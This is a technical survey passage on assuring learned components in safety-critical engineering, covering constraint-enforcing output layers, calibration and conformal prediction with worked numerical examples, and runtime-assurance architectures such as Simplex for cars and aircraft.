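The condition that the truth satisfies the constraints is easy to overlook. Iftakher and colleagues tested a case where it fails, training networks to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2 under the rule y ≤ x. The layer enforced the rule almost perfectly but raised the mean squared error from 0.028 to 0.99. No method that obeys the rule could have done much better, because the best prediction it allows, y = x, has an average squared error of about 1.03 over that range. Building in a wrong constraint forces the component to make errors, and checking its predictions against reference data is the obvious way to detect them.

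### Exact layers and layers with a tolerance

How far "cannot output a violation" is literally true depends on the constraints. *HardNet* (2024) presents a closed-form layer for constraints that are linear in the output. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, give its formula for limits of the form b₁ ≤ Ay ≤ b₂:

P(y) = y + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹[relu(b₁ − Ay) − relu(Ay − b₂)]

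Each relu term is zero when the output respects the limit and equals the violation when it doesn't. The limits may depend on the network's input, as demand does. The layer's output satisfies the limits exactly, apart from rounding. *HardNet* also proves that networks with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

The formula requires AAᵀ to be invertible, so the rows of A must be linearly independent, which means A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. This rules out some ordinary problems. For example, if two generators each have a capacity limit and must together meet demand, the three constraints give A three rows for two outputs.

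HardNet's "projection" moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits that already hold, so that fixing one limit can't break another. The result isn't always the nearest allowed point. Suppose the limits are y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 10, and the raw output is (0, 1). The nearest allowed point is (0, 0), but HardNet keeps y₁ + 3y₂ at its current value of 3 and returns (3, 0). If the truth is (0, 0), the layer has tripled the error, so the guarantee that the output never moves further from the truth doesn't apply to HardNet.

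Πnet finds the nearest point in any convex set iteratively, using operator splitting, which breaks a complicated set into two simple ones and projects onto each in turn. If the second generator in the dispatch example has a limit of 40, a simplified version of the method moves from the balanced (55, 45) to (55, 40), which respects the limit, then to (57.5, 42.5), which restores the balance, then to (57.5, 40) and (58.75, 41.25). The steps approach (60, 40), the nearest dispatch that meets both requirements. The full method adds correction terms, based on the raw output, that make it converge to the nearest allowed point in general.

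A real system must stop after a finite number of steps. Grontas and colleagues end on the step that restores the equations, so equalities hold exactly while inequalities hold only approximately. In the example, the dispatch would balance, but the second generator might be slightly over its limit, at 40.01. More steps bring the excess as close to zero as an engineer wants.

Many physical laws are not linear. In an alternating-current grid, for instance, power flows depend on products of voltages. Layers for such constraints replace the curved constraint with its straight-line approximation at the current output, project onto that, and repeat. If c(y) = 0 is the constraint and B is the matrix of its slopes, each step of ENFORCE is

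y ← y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹c(y)

The constraint y² = 4 allows only 2 and −2. From a raw output of 3, the steps give 2.17, 2.006 and 2.00001. From −0.1, the first step overshoots to about −20, and later steps settle at −2. If the true value was 2, the error has grown from 2.1 to 4. The guarantee fails because the allowed set is two separate points and so isn't convex.

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove that their steps converge if the raw output starts close enough to the allowed set. ENFORCE stops when the violation falls below a chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. If it reaches the maximum first, it returns an output that still breaks the constraint. In their first test, the tolerance applied to the average violation over a batch, so a single output could exceed it. For safety-critical use, an engineer would presumably want to apply the tolerance to the largest violation instead.

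Iftakher and colleagues' KKT-Hardnet layer applies Newton's method to the equations that a nearest allowed point must satisfy. Like ENFORCE, it uses repeated straight-line approximation. It converges faster near a solution but needs second derivatives of the constraints.

In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) found that repeating HardNet's step can stall on curved constraints, because the output has to stay parallel to boundaries that curve away from the allowed set. They add a small number ε to the matrix before inverting it, which loosens that restriction and shortens the steps. They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero under regularity conditions, including one that rules out places where the violation is positive but no small change reduces it.

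An experiment with HardNet++ shows that a layer proven to converge eventually can still violate its constraints in practice. A network planned ten steps for a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle. After 500 iterations of the HardNet++ layer, the average violation of the vehicle's equations of motion was 0.0013, but the worst over 100 test cases was 0.058. The worst for a network trained with a penalty for violations was 0.209. DC3, an older method, satisfied the equations of motion exactly but violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066, compared with 0.006 for HardNet++.

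| Layer | Constraints it handles | How well the output satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | linear in the output, independent | exactly |
| Πnet | convex | equations exactly, inequalities approximately |
| KKT-Hardnet | non-linear | exactly if linear in the output, otherwise to a solver tolerance |
| ENFORCE | non-linear | exactly for equations linear in the output, otherwise to a tolerance if the raw output is close enough |
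| HardNet++ | non-linear | to a tolerance, under regularity conditions |

The constraints that matter most for safety are often not the easiest to enforce. Grontas and colleagues use Πnet to plan paths for fleets of vehicles. Their layer keeps every path within limits on position, speed and acceleration, but it does not prevent collisions between vehicles. The positions that avoid a collision don't form a convex set, because a vehicle can pass on either side of another but not through it. Grontas and colleagues leave this constraint to future work.

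### Accuracy and running time

A correct constraint can make a network more accurate, because it supplies information that the training data lack. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann trained networks on just 100 examples of an oscillating function whose input and two outputs satisfy a known equation, then tested them on 100,000 points.

| Network | Average error | Largest violation | Time for 1,000 inputs |
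|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.339% | 17.13% | 0.002 s |
| With a penalty | 0.944% | 7.77% | 0.002 s |
| ENFORCE | 0.060% | 0.00% | 0.008 s |

The extra six milliseconds come from the layer alone, so they would matter less in a larger network. ENFORCE was more accurate than the ordinary network even with the layer removed after training.

Building in constraints doesn't always improve accuracy. Iftakher and colleagues simulated a distillation column that separates two refrigerants and enforced six equations, mostly material balances. The average violation fell from 0.24 to about 10⁻⁸, but the mean squared error rose from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.11. They suggest this is because an ordinary network fits the raw data even where the data do not obey the physics. When Lastrucci and Schweidtmann ran the same case, the error rose far less, from 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for an ordinary network to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for KKT-Hardnet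 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for ENFORCE. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend at least as much on the implementation as on the constraints.

For dispatch and similar problems, the relevant comparison is with a conventional solver. On a test problem with 200 variables and 150 non-linear equations, ENFORCE took 0.14 seconds for a batch of 833 cases, while the solver IPOPT took 3.4 seconds, even assuming every case had its own processor. ENFORCE's solutions were about 6% worse than IPOPT's. An ordinary network reached an objective of −53, compared with the solver's best of −29 (lower is better), but only by violating the constraints by as much as 497.

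Because a projection layer takes time to run, developers may be tempted to drop it. In *DAE-HardNet*, Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025) extend projection to differential equations, such as those for heat spreading through a solid. They observe that the network's predictions before and after projection are similar by the end of training, and suggest that for some problems the layer can be bypassed in use. Without the layer, however, the component is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

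### The worst violation of a power-flow network

Engineers who leave the layer out can still ask how bad a violation could get. Andreas Venzke and colleagues did this for networks that predict generator schedules by searching for the allowed input that causes the largest violation. They described the ReLU network with the same mixed-integer constraints used to check whether any allowed input breaks a limit, but had the solver maximise the overload on a line or generator over every pattern of demand in a given range.

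The result is a figure in megawatts, which is often more useful to a grid operator than a yes-or-no answer. If the worst overload on a line rated at 100 megawatts is 3 megawatts, the operator can keep 3 megawatts of the line's capacity in reserve, or retrain the network against a limit of 97 and compute the worst case again. The operator can't get this figure from test data, because the largest violation in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest that can occur.

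Computing an exact worst-case bound on how far a network's schedule can violate the grid's limits scales poorly, as exact verification generally does, and is easiest when the grid equations are linear. A projection layer avoids this computation because its guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights. However, neither method shows that a schedule is close to the right one.

### Logical rules

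Detectors and classifiers need constraints of another kind, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at once". The failure rate of more than 90% on ROAD-R, the driving data set with 243 such rules, can occur even if a detector rarely breaks any single rule. A detector that broke each rule independently in 1% of its predictions would break at least one rule in 91% of them. Accuracy on individual labels therefore gives little assurance that the labels for a whole scene make sense together.

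Researchers build rules into a network in two main ways. The first turns a rule into a term in the loss. Suppose the rule is that "red" and "green" can't both be true, and a detector gives "red" a confidence of 0.9 and "green" a confidence of 0.7. If the two were independent, the probability of breaking the rule would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which training can add to the loss. Like any penalty, this reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

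The second way builds the rule into an output layer. The traffic-light rule becomes the inequality red + green ≤ 1. The layer enforces it by projection, which here subtracts 0.3 from each confidence, lowering red from 0.9 to 0.6 and green from 0.7 to 0.4. If the detector reports every label above 0.5, it now reports only "red". The layer can enforce an implication such as "if it is a cyclist, it is a road user" in the same way, as the inequality cyclist ≤ road user.

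Rules with three or more parts are harder to enforce. "The light is red, amber or green" becomes red + amber + green ≥ 1, but three confidences of 0.4 satisfy this inequality even though the detector reports no colour. The layer has to push at least one confidence above 0.5, and the outputs that meet this condition don't form a convex set. Finding labels that satisfy many such rules together is the 3-SAT problem, so no known method is fast in every case.

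Correcting a report to obey the rule can also make it worse. If the light in the example is really green, the raw report of "red and green" includes the right answer, but the corrected report of "red" doesn't. The correction does move the confidences slightly closer to the truth, from a distance of 0.95 to 0.85, as the theorem about convex sets guarantees. But a car acts on the reported label, and a planner that received the contradictory report could have slowed down.

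### Silencing the warning

The main objection to building constraints in is that it removes a warning. A violated constraint, such as a dispatch that doesn't balance or a light with two colours, shows that something is wrong even when the right answer is unknown. Projection turns that output into one that looks normal. In the dispatch example, a program that checks the power balance would have rejected (60, 50) and called a conventional solver. It would accept the projected output, (55, 45), which is almost as far from the right answer.

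Supporters can reply that engineers can keep this information. The layer already computes the correction, so the system can record its size, raise an alarm when it is large, and perhaps hand over to a fallback. The projection is the allowed output closest to the raw output, so if the truth satisfies the constraints, the raw error is at least as large as the correction. In the dispatch example, the correction of 7.1 means that the raw dispatch was wrong by at least 7.1.

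This reply seems right, but the alarm has limits. A small correction doesn't show that the raw output was accurate. A raw dispatch of (60, 40) balances and needs no correction, yet it is 28.3 away from (80, 20). The checking program would also have missed that error, so projection is no worse than checking in this case. With a layer like HardNet's, which doesn't always pick the nearest point, a large correction may also overstate the error. For example, moving (0, 1) to (3, 0) is a correction of 3.2, even if the raw output was only 1 away from the truth.

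Training can also make the alarm less informative. If the loss depends only on the projected output, the raw output can drift. Raw dispatches of (80, 20), (90, 30) and (130, 70) all project to (80, 20), so all three have the same loss, although the last needs a correction of 70.7. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann discourage this drift by adding the average squared correction to the loss. They add it to improve accuracy and speed, and it halved the number of projection steps their network needed in use. The same term should make an alarm more informative, because large corrections become unusual. Engineers could measure the normal range of corrections on reference data and set the alarm threshold above it.

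Some hard-constrained networks produce no inconsistent predictions to record. In "predict-and-complete" designs, which include DC3's treatment of equations, the network predicts only some of the outputs and the constraints determine the rest. Such a network might predict 60 for the first generator, and the layer would fill in 40 for the second. The dispatch always balances, but the network makes no separate prediction for the second generator that could be checked against the first.

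## The case for calibration against reference data

Proofs and constraint layers both start from a written rule, and nobody can write a complete one for a camera-based obstacle detector or a program that predicts where a pedestrian will walk. But people can mark the pedestrians in a photograph and record where a pedestrian actually went. Supporters of calibration argue that such data are enough for a useful safety claim. Engineers run the component on reference data not used in training, count its errors, and report an error rate with a known margin of uncertainty.

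If a detector mislabels 500 of 10,000 reference images, and those images are a random sample of the images it will process in use, its error rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The calculation is the same for a network of any size.

A learned component in a car needs to attach an accurate confidence to each output, because an average error rate doesn't show how reliable a particular output is. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. The planner should then brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.1%. If the detector reports 0.05% in situations where a pedestrian is present 1% of the time, the car will drive on when it should brake.

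### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label, and P̂ is the stated confidence. For example, 80% of all predictions with a confidence of 0.8 must be right.

Nobody can check this for every p, because a reference set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of exactly 0.8137. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the component is calibrated and below it if the component is overconfident.

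The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and another holds 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 70% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here 5 points).

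Grouping predictions into bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 85% and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 95% and are right 85% of the time. Every confidence is off by 10 points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the measured gap is zero. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that the true calibration error of binned predictions can be lower than that of the original predictions, but never higher. When they recalibrated an image classifier and measured it with 15 bins, as Guo and colleagues had done, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large.

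Binning may not reveal the full calibration error of a component whose confidences vary continuously, however many bins engineers use. One remedy is to let the component state only a fixed number of different confidences, say 100, so that engineers can measure its calibration error from a finite sample. They first fit a smooth correction to the reference data, then group the corrected values into bins and have the component report each bin's average.

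A calibrated component can still be useless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "50% dog" for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. It is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

Averages can also conceal a dangerous condition. Take 1,000 detections that all carry a confidence of 90%:

| Condition | Detections | Right | Accuracy |
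|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Night | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Calibration is perfect on average, with an ECE of zero, but 30% of the night detections are wrong, three times the rate that their confidence implies. A correction based only on confidence cannot fix this, because all 1,000 detections have the same confidence and would receive the same new one. The correction must depend on whether the detection was made at night.

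### Temperature scaling

The most popular way to correct a classifier's confidences changes a single number. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each label and then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in label k = exp(zₖ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to confidences. In an ordinary network, T equals 1. With two labels whose scores are 3 and 0, the first label gets a confidence of 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The method doesn't change the weights, and it uses reference data to choose the T that minimises the average of −log(confidence in the correct label). The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores always preserves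 the predicted labels.

Guo and colleagues made the method popular after finding that the accurate networks of the time were badly overconfident. They suggested that this happens because training can still lower the loss by raising the confidences once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose.

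Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that a still newer generation was underconfident. The table shows two networks from the 2017 study and two from the 2025 study. The studies formed their bins differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

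| Network | Study | Images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 2017 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 2017 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 2025 | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2025 | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |

ConvNeXt, one of the underconfident newer networks, labelled 86.2% of the images correctly, compared with 81.8% for the Vision Transformer. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about medical images are still overconfident, across model families, sizes and prompt wordings. An engineer therefore can't infer from a network's age or accuracy whether its confidences are too high or too low, and has to measure them on data from the task at hand. A correction based on those data holds only under similar conditions, and Hekler and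 colleagues found that it could make the confidences worse under severe distribution shift.

Temperature scaling can also go wrong when the reference set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the component makes no mistakes on the reference set, the best T is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. A component with a true error rate of 2% has a 36% chance of getting all 50 cases right in a reference set of that size, and the correction would then make it as overconfident as possible. A simple safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1, so that the correction can lower confidences but not raise them. However, this leaves an underconfident network like ConvNeXt underconfident.

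### Split conformal prediction

Temperature scaling improves confidences but doesn't guarantee anything about them. Conformal prediction does give a guarantee, by replacing the single answer with a set of answers. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, works with a component that can serve as an example, a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway. For such a network, the usual version, called split conformal prediction, works as follows:

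1. Train the network μ on one set of data and then freeze it.
2. Take n reference cases. For each one, compute a score that measures how wrong the network was. Here the score is the distance between the true offset y and the estimate μ(x).
3. Choose an acceptable error rate a. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − a)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For each new image x, report every offset whose score would be at most q, which is the range from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

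With 99 reference cases and an error rate of 10%, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.2 metres and the network estimates an offset of 3 metres, the system reports a range of 1.8 to 4.2 metres.

The coverage theorem states that the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − a:

P(Y is in the set for X) ≥ 1 − a

If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), so the sets aren't much more conservative than necessary.

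The proof assumes only that the reference cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This holds when all of them are independent draws from the same conditions. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It falls within the threshold if it is among the 90 lowest, so the chance that it does is 90 in 100.

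The theorem holds for any network and any distribution of the data, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) stress in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A poor network has large scores, so its sets are wide, but they still contain the truth as often as the theorem guarantees. The method also works for labels. If the score is 1 minus the confidence in the true label and the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. A detector that gives "pedestrian" 0.6, "cyclist" 0.3 and "signpost" 0.1 would report "pedestrian or cyclist". The confidences don't have to be calibrated for the guarantee to hold.

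Exchangeability is a strong condition. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive video frames cover less than six minutes of one drive, in the same light and on the same few streets, so a frame from next week's drive isn't exchangeable with them. Engineers who want a guarantee for new drives should treat each drive, not each frame, as one case.

### How many reference cases

The 90% in the runway example is an average over all the reference sets that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. If its cases happen to be easy, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% for as long as they use that threshold. For independent cases and scores without ties, the actual coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 cases these are 90 and 10, which gives a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of

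√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 101) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. Coverage of 87% or 93% would be unremarkable, and nearly half of all possible reference sets give less than 90%. With 9,999 cases the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

Engineers who need assurance about the reference set they actually have can choose a stricter threshold. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give a formula for this. To be 1 − β sure that the error rate is at most a, run the method with the smaller error rate

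a − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2n)

For a = 10%, β = 5% and 1,000 cases, this comes to 6.1%. With 99 cases the result is negative, so the formula can't be used. But the formula is a cautious approximation, and the beta distribution shows that taking the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of reference sets.

A reference set can also be too small for the method to work. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, and the method has to report every possible value. To avoid this with an error rate of a, n must be at least 1/a − 1. An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 cases and an error rate of 0.1% needs at least 999, so very low error rates can require more data than anyone can collect.

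### From prediction sets to motion plans

Robotics researchers have widely used conformal prediction to forecast the movements of pedestrians and other agents, as Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. A planner can treat the resulting prediction sets as obstacles. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and in 99 recorded walks the 90th smallest prediction error was 0.8 metres. The pedestrian has a 90% probability of being within 0.8 metres of the predicted point. If the pedestrian and the robot each have a radius of about 0.4 metres, a plan that keeps the robot's centre at least 1.6 metres from the predicted point has at most a 10% probability of a collision at that moment, because the two can collide only if the pedestrian is outside the 0.8-metre disc. The probability should usually be much lower,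 since a pedestrian who leaves the disc may well walk away from the robot.

Misses can add up over the steps of a plan. If the robot plans five steps ahead with a separate 90% disc for each step, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50%. Using a 98% disc for each step keeps that chance at or below 10% but makes every disc larger. Another option is to treat each recorded walk as a single case and use its largest error over the five steps as the score, so that a single threshold covers the whole plan.

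Exchangeability may not fully hold in this use. Pedestrians react to robots, so a new planner changes the behaviour the predictor must predict, and walks recorded around the old planner may no longer be representative.

### Warnings for test pilots

Feldman and colleagues at Stanford University and in the US Air Force applied conformal prediction to flight testing, where pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The pilots need a signal to abort a manoeuvre before it becomes dangerous. The study tested a monitor that gives this signal, using only simulated flights.

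The simulated manoeuvre was a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies full rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A flight counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity), and the monitor had to give its warning at least 0.25 seconds earlier. The researchers varied the aircraft's parameters at random within a known range and ran simulations until they had 50 unsafe flights, along with a larger number of safe ones.

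The monitor takes the three latest readings, 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear model to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It then scores the predicted state by subtracting its squared distance to the nearest safe example from its squared distance to the nearest unsafe one. A low score means the flight resembles those that became unsafe. Conformal prediction sets the score below which the alarm sounds, so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights.

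The researchers built the monitor ten times from ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 flights. The share of unsafe flights it missed stayed below the chosen limit. A monitor that always sounds the alarm would also pass this test, so they also measured how often it stayed silent during safe flights. It did better on this measure than three of the four alternatives. The exception was a simpler method that checks the predicted sideways acceleration directly. That method relies on a known numerical limit, while the nearest-example score is meant for cases where no such limit exists. The experiment confirms that the guarantee holds, but it doesn't yet show an advantage in those cases.

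The guarantee has other limits. It treats the real aircraft as one more random draw from the simulated range, so it depends on both the simulator and that range being right. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can usefully guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A quarter of a second is about how long people take to react to a signal, so the pilot has hardly any time left to recover.

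The design's promised miss rate is a share of the unsafe flights, not of all flights, and that choice is worth copying. If one flight in a hundred became unsafe, a monitor that never sounded the alarm would have an overall error rate of only 1%, even though it missed every unsafe flight.

### No guarantee for each individual input

The same problem affects ordinary conformal prediction, because its guarantee is an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose statements to patients are right 95% of the time overall but never right for patients under 25. It would be better to have a guarantee for every input x:

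P(Y is in the set for X | X = x) ≥ 1 − a

Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that this guarantee is impossible in any useful form. When inputs are continuous, a method that gives the guarantee for every possible distribution of the data must produce prediction ranges with infinite average length at almost every input. The reference data almost certainly contain no case with exactly the input x, so without an assumption about how the truth varies from one input to another, it could take any value at x. Only a range that includes every value is then certain to contain it.

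Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − a within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage. Suppose a is 5% and δ is 10%. If the sets miss at most 0.5% of all cases, and every miss falls in one group that makes up 10% of cases, that group's error rate is at most 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5%. But this requires 99.5% sets everywhere, which may be far wider than 95% sets. Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better on average set width.

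Coverage is hard to guarantee for groups of every possible shape. A method with 95% coverage misses 5% of cases. If the input determines which cases it misses, someone could define a group containing all the misses and an equal number of successes. That group would make up 10% of cases and have an error rate of 50%.

The impossibility disappears under stronger assumptions. If the truth varies smoothly with the input, some methods have coverage at each input that approaches the target as the data grow. For a finite sample without such an assumption, the limits still hold, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) confirms in its review of recent attempts to go beyond average coverage.

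### Coverage by group

A partial remedy is to divide the operating domain into groups in advance, such as day and night, and run split conformal prediction separately in each. The theorem then applies within each group, so both the day sets and the night sets contain the truth 90% of the time. The night sets become larger, which is a useful signal to the planner. Stated confidences can also be calibrated separately for each group. In the table of 1,000 detections, the system would then report 95% by day and 70% at night.

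Valentin's proposed certification procedure includes separate checks of this kind. The thesis gives an example of a prediction that is perfectly calibrated on average but uncalibrated under particular conditions, and proposes testing calibration within subgroups defined by meaningful features of the scene. Setting separate accuracy targets for different driving scenarios, as the National Academies propose, requires the same kind of evidence.

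Each group needs its own reference data. Three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five types of road make 60 combinations, which would need 5,940 cases at 99 each. If engineers prefer overlapping groups, such as "night" and "rain", Barber and colleagues show that the system can compute a threshold for each group that an input belongs to and use the largest, with a small correction. This is practical only if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. For example, suppose engineers want coverage among all images within some distance of the current one. For tiny photographs made up of 3,072 numbers, another of Barber and colleagues' theorems implies that with 1,535 examples or fewer, no method can guarantee this with sets essentially narrower than those of the crude method.

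The system also has to identify which group each case belongs to. A clock or a light sensor can show that it is night. But if the detector does badly on pedestrians who carry large objects, engineers can't easily give them a separate threshold, because the system would first have to recognise them.

### What makes reference data fit for the purpose

All these guarantees are only as reliable as the data behind them. Valentin reports that the European Union's aviation safety agency makes assurance of the data set a key part of its guidance on neural networks. The most important properties of the data are independence from training, correct labels, and enough cases from rare conditions.

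The reference set needs to be independent of the training data because networks do better on examples they have trained on. If some training images end up in the reference set, the scores are too small and the thresholds too low. Putting two frames from the same second of video in different sets is almost as bad as including a copy, and harder to spot. It is safest to split the data by drive, city or aircraft before training begins.

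Reference data can also lose its independence through reuse. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 reference cases and keeps the best. If every version has a true error rate of 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, the version it keeps will typically show an error rate of about 3.7%, purely by luck. The team needs fresh data to measure that version's error rate. Some methods can safely use the same examples twice. Feldman and colleagues used their 50 unsafe flights both as examples for the monitor and to set its threshold, measuring each flight against the other 49.

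Errors in the labels can make a component look worse or better than it is. If a component is wrong 1% of the time and 2% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the measured error rate will be about 3%. Overestimating the error rate is less dangerous than underestimating it, which can happen when the annotators and the component make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a set of images, and annotators overlook 20 who are far away in the dark. The detector misses the same 20 and 10 others. Measured against the reference data, it misses 10 of 980 pedestrians, or 1%, but its true miss rate is 3%. More images labelled in the same way won't correct this, but a more accurate reference, such as a laser scan or a second camera closer to the scene, might.

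Conformal prediction has the same problem, because its theorem concerns the recorded label. If the sets contain the recorded label 90% of the time and 2% of the labels are wrong, engineers can only be sure that the sets contain the true label at least 88% of the time.

A random sample contains few examples of rare conditions. If one image in 1,000 shows a road in thick fog, a reference set of 10,000 images will have about ten such images, barely more than the nine that a separate 10% threshold requires. Engineers can collect extra fog images, and should do so for separate thresholds, but the reference set then no longer matches the conditions of use, so they have to weight the results to get a correct overall figure. For example, the detector that is wrong 5% of the time by day and 30% at night has an overall error rate of 10% if a fifth of its detections are at night. In a reference set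 with equal numbers of day and night detections, its unweighted error rate would be 17.5%.

Collecting extra data works only for conditions that someone has thought of. A random sample will contain some unforeseen conditions, roughly in proportion to how often they occur, but a condition that occurs in one case in 100,000 will probably be missing from a set of 10,000. If it is missing, the component could fail every time in that condition without changing the measured error rate.

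## The case for limiting the component at run time

Supporters of run-time limits accept that reference data will miss some dangerous conditions. In an approach called runtime assurance, they put a small, verified program between the learned component and the actuators and let it overrule the component. If that program can always keep the system safe, whatever the component outputs, engineers don't need to verify the component for safety and only have to check that it is useful.

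Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange the items, check that the result is in order (which takes a single pass through the list) and set a time limit. If the fast program is late or returns an unsorted list, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

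Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the argument to aircraft, using an architecture that keeps any unexpected behavior by the learned component from affecting safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, at least until researchers can prove enough about neural networks.

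### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because the right command may be unknown. The decision module in a Simplex architecture therefore checks whether the fallback could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the module lets the command through, even if the command is poor. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

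Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with full braking at 5 m/s² as its fallback. The stopping distance is

v² ÷ 2b = 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres before it starts to slow, so the system must switch to the fallback while at least 44 metres remain. The learned controller can safely be wrong at 60 metres because the fallback still has room to stop the car, but at 43 metres even a perfect fallback would be too late.

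The 44-metre figure assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². The car may then speed up for 0.3 seconds, reach 20.9 m/s and need almost 50 metres to stop. The switching rule has to allow for the worst command the component could give in that time, however unlikely it is. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues also point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that control programs on an overloaded processor miss deadlines, and that a common response is to repeat the last command. Three missed cycles of 0.1 seconds would add another 6 metres to the stopping distance.

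The rule also depends on the fallback working as well as engineers assumed. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a car that switches to the fallback at 44 metres hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

Sha writes that engineers using such a design have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that supervises it, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. To help meet the first requirement, NASA ran the assurance software independently of the autopilot in its flight tests of small drones (Ancel et al., 2024).

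Simplex predates deep learning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on live safety-critical systems. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of its use in service. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. This protects the passengers but prevents the better controller from using its full abilities.

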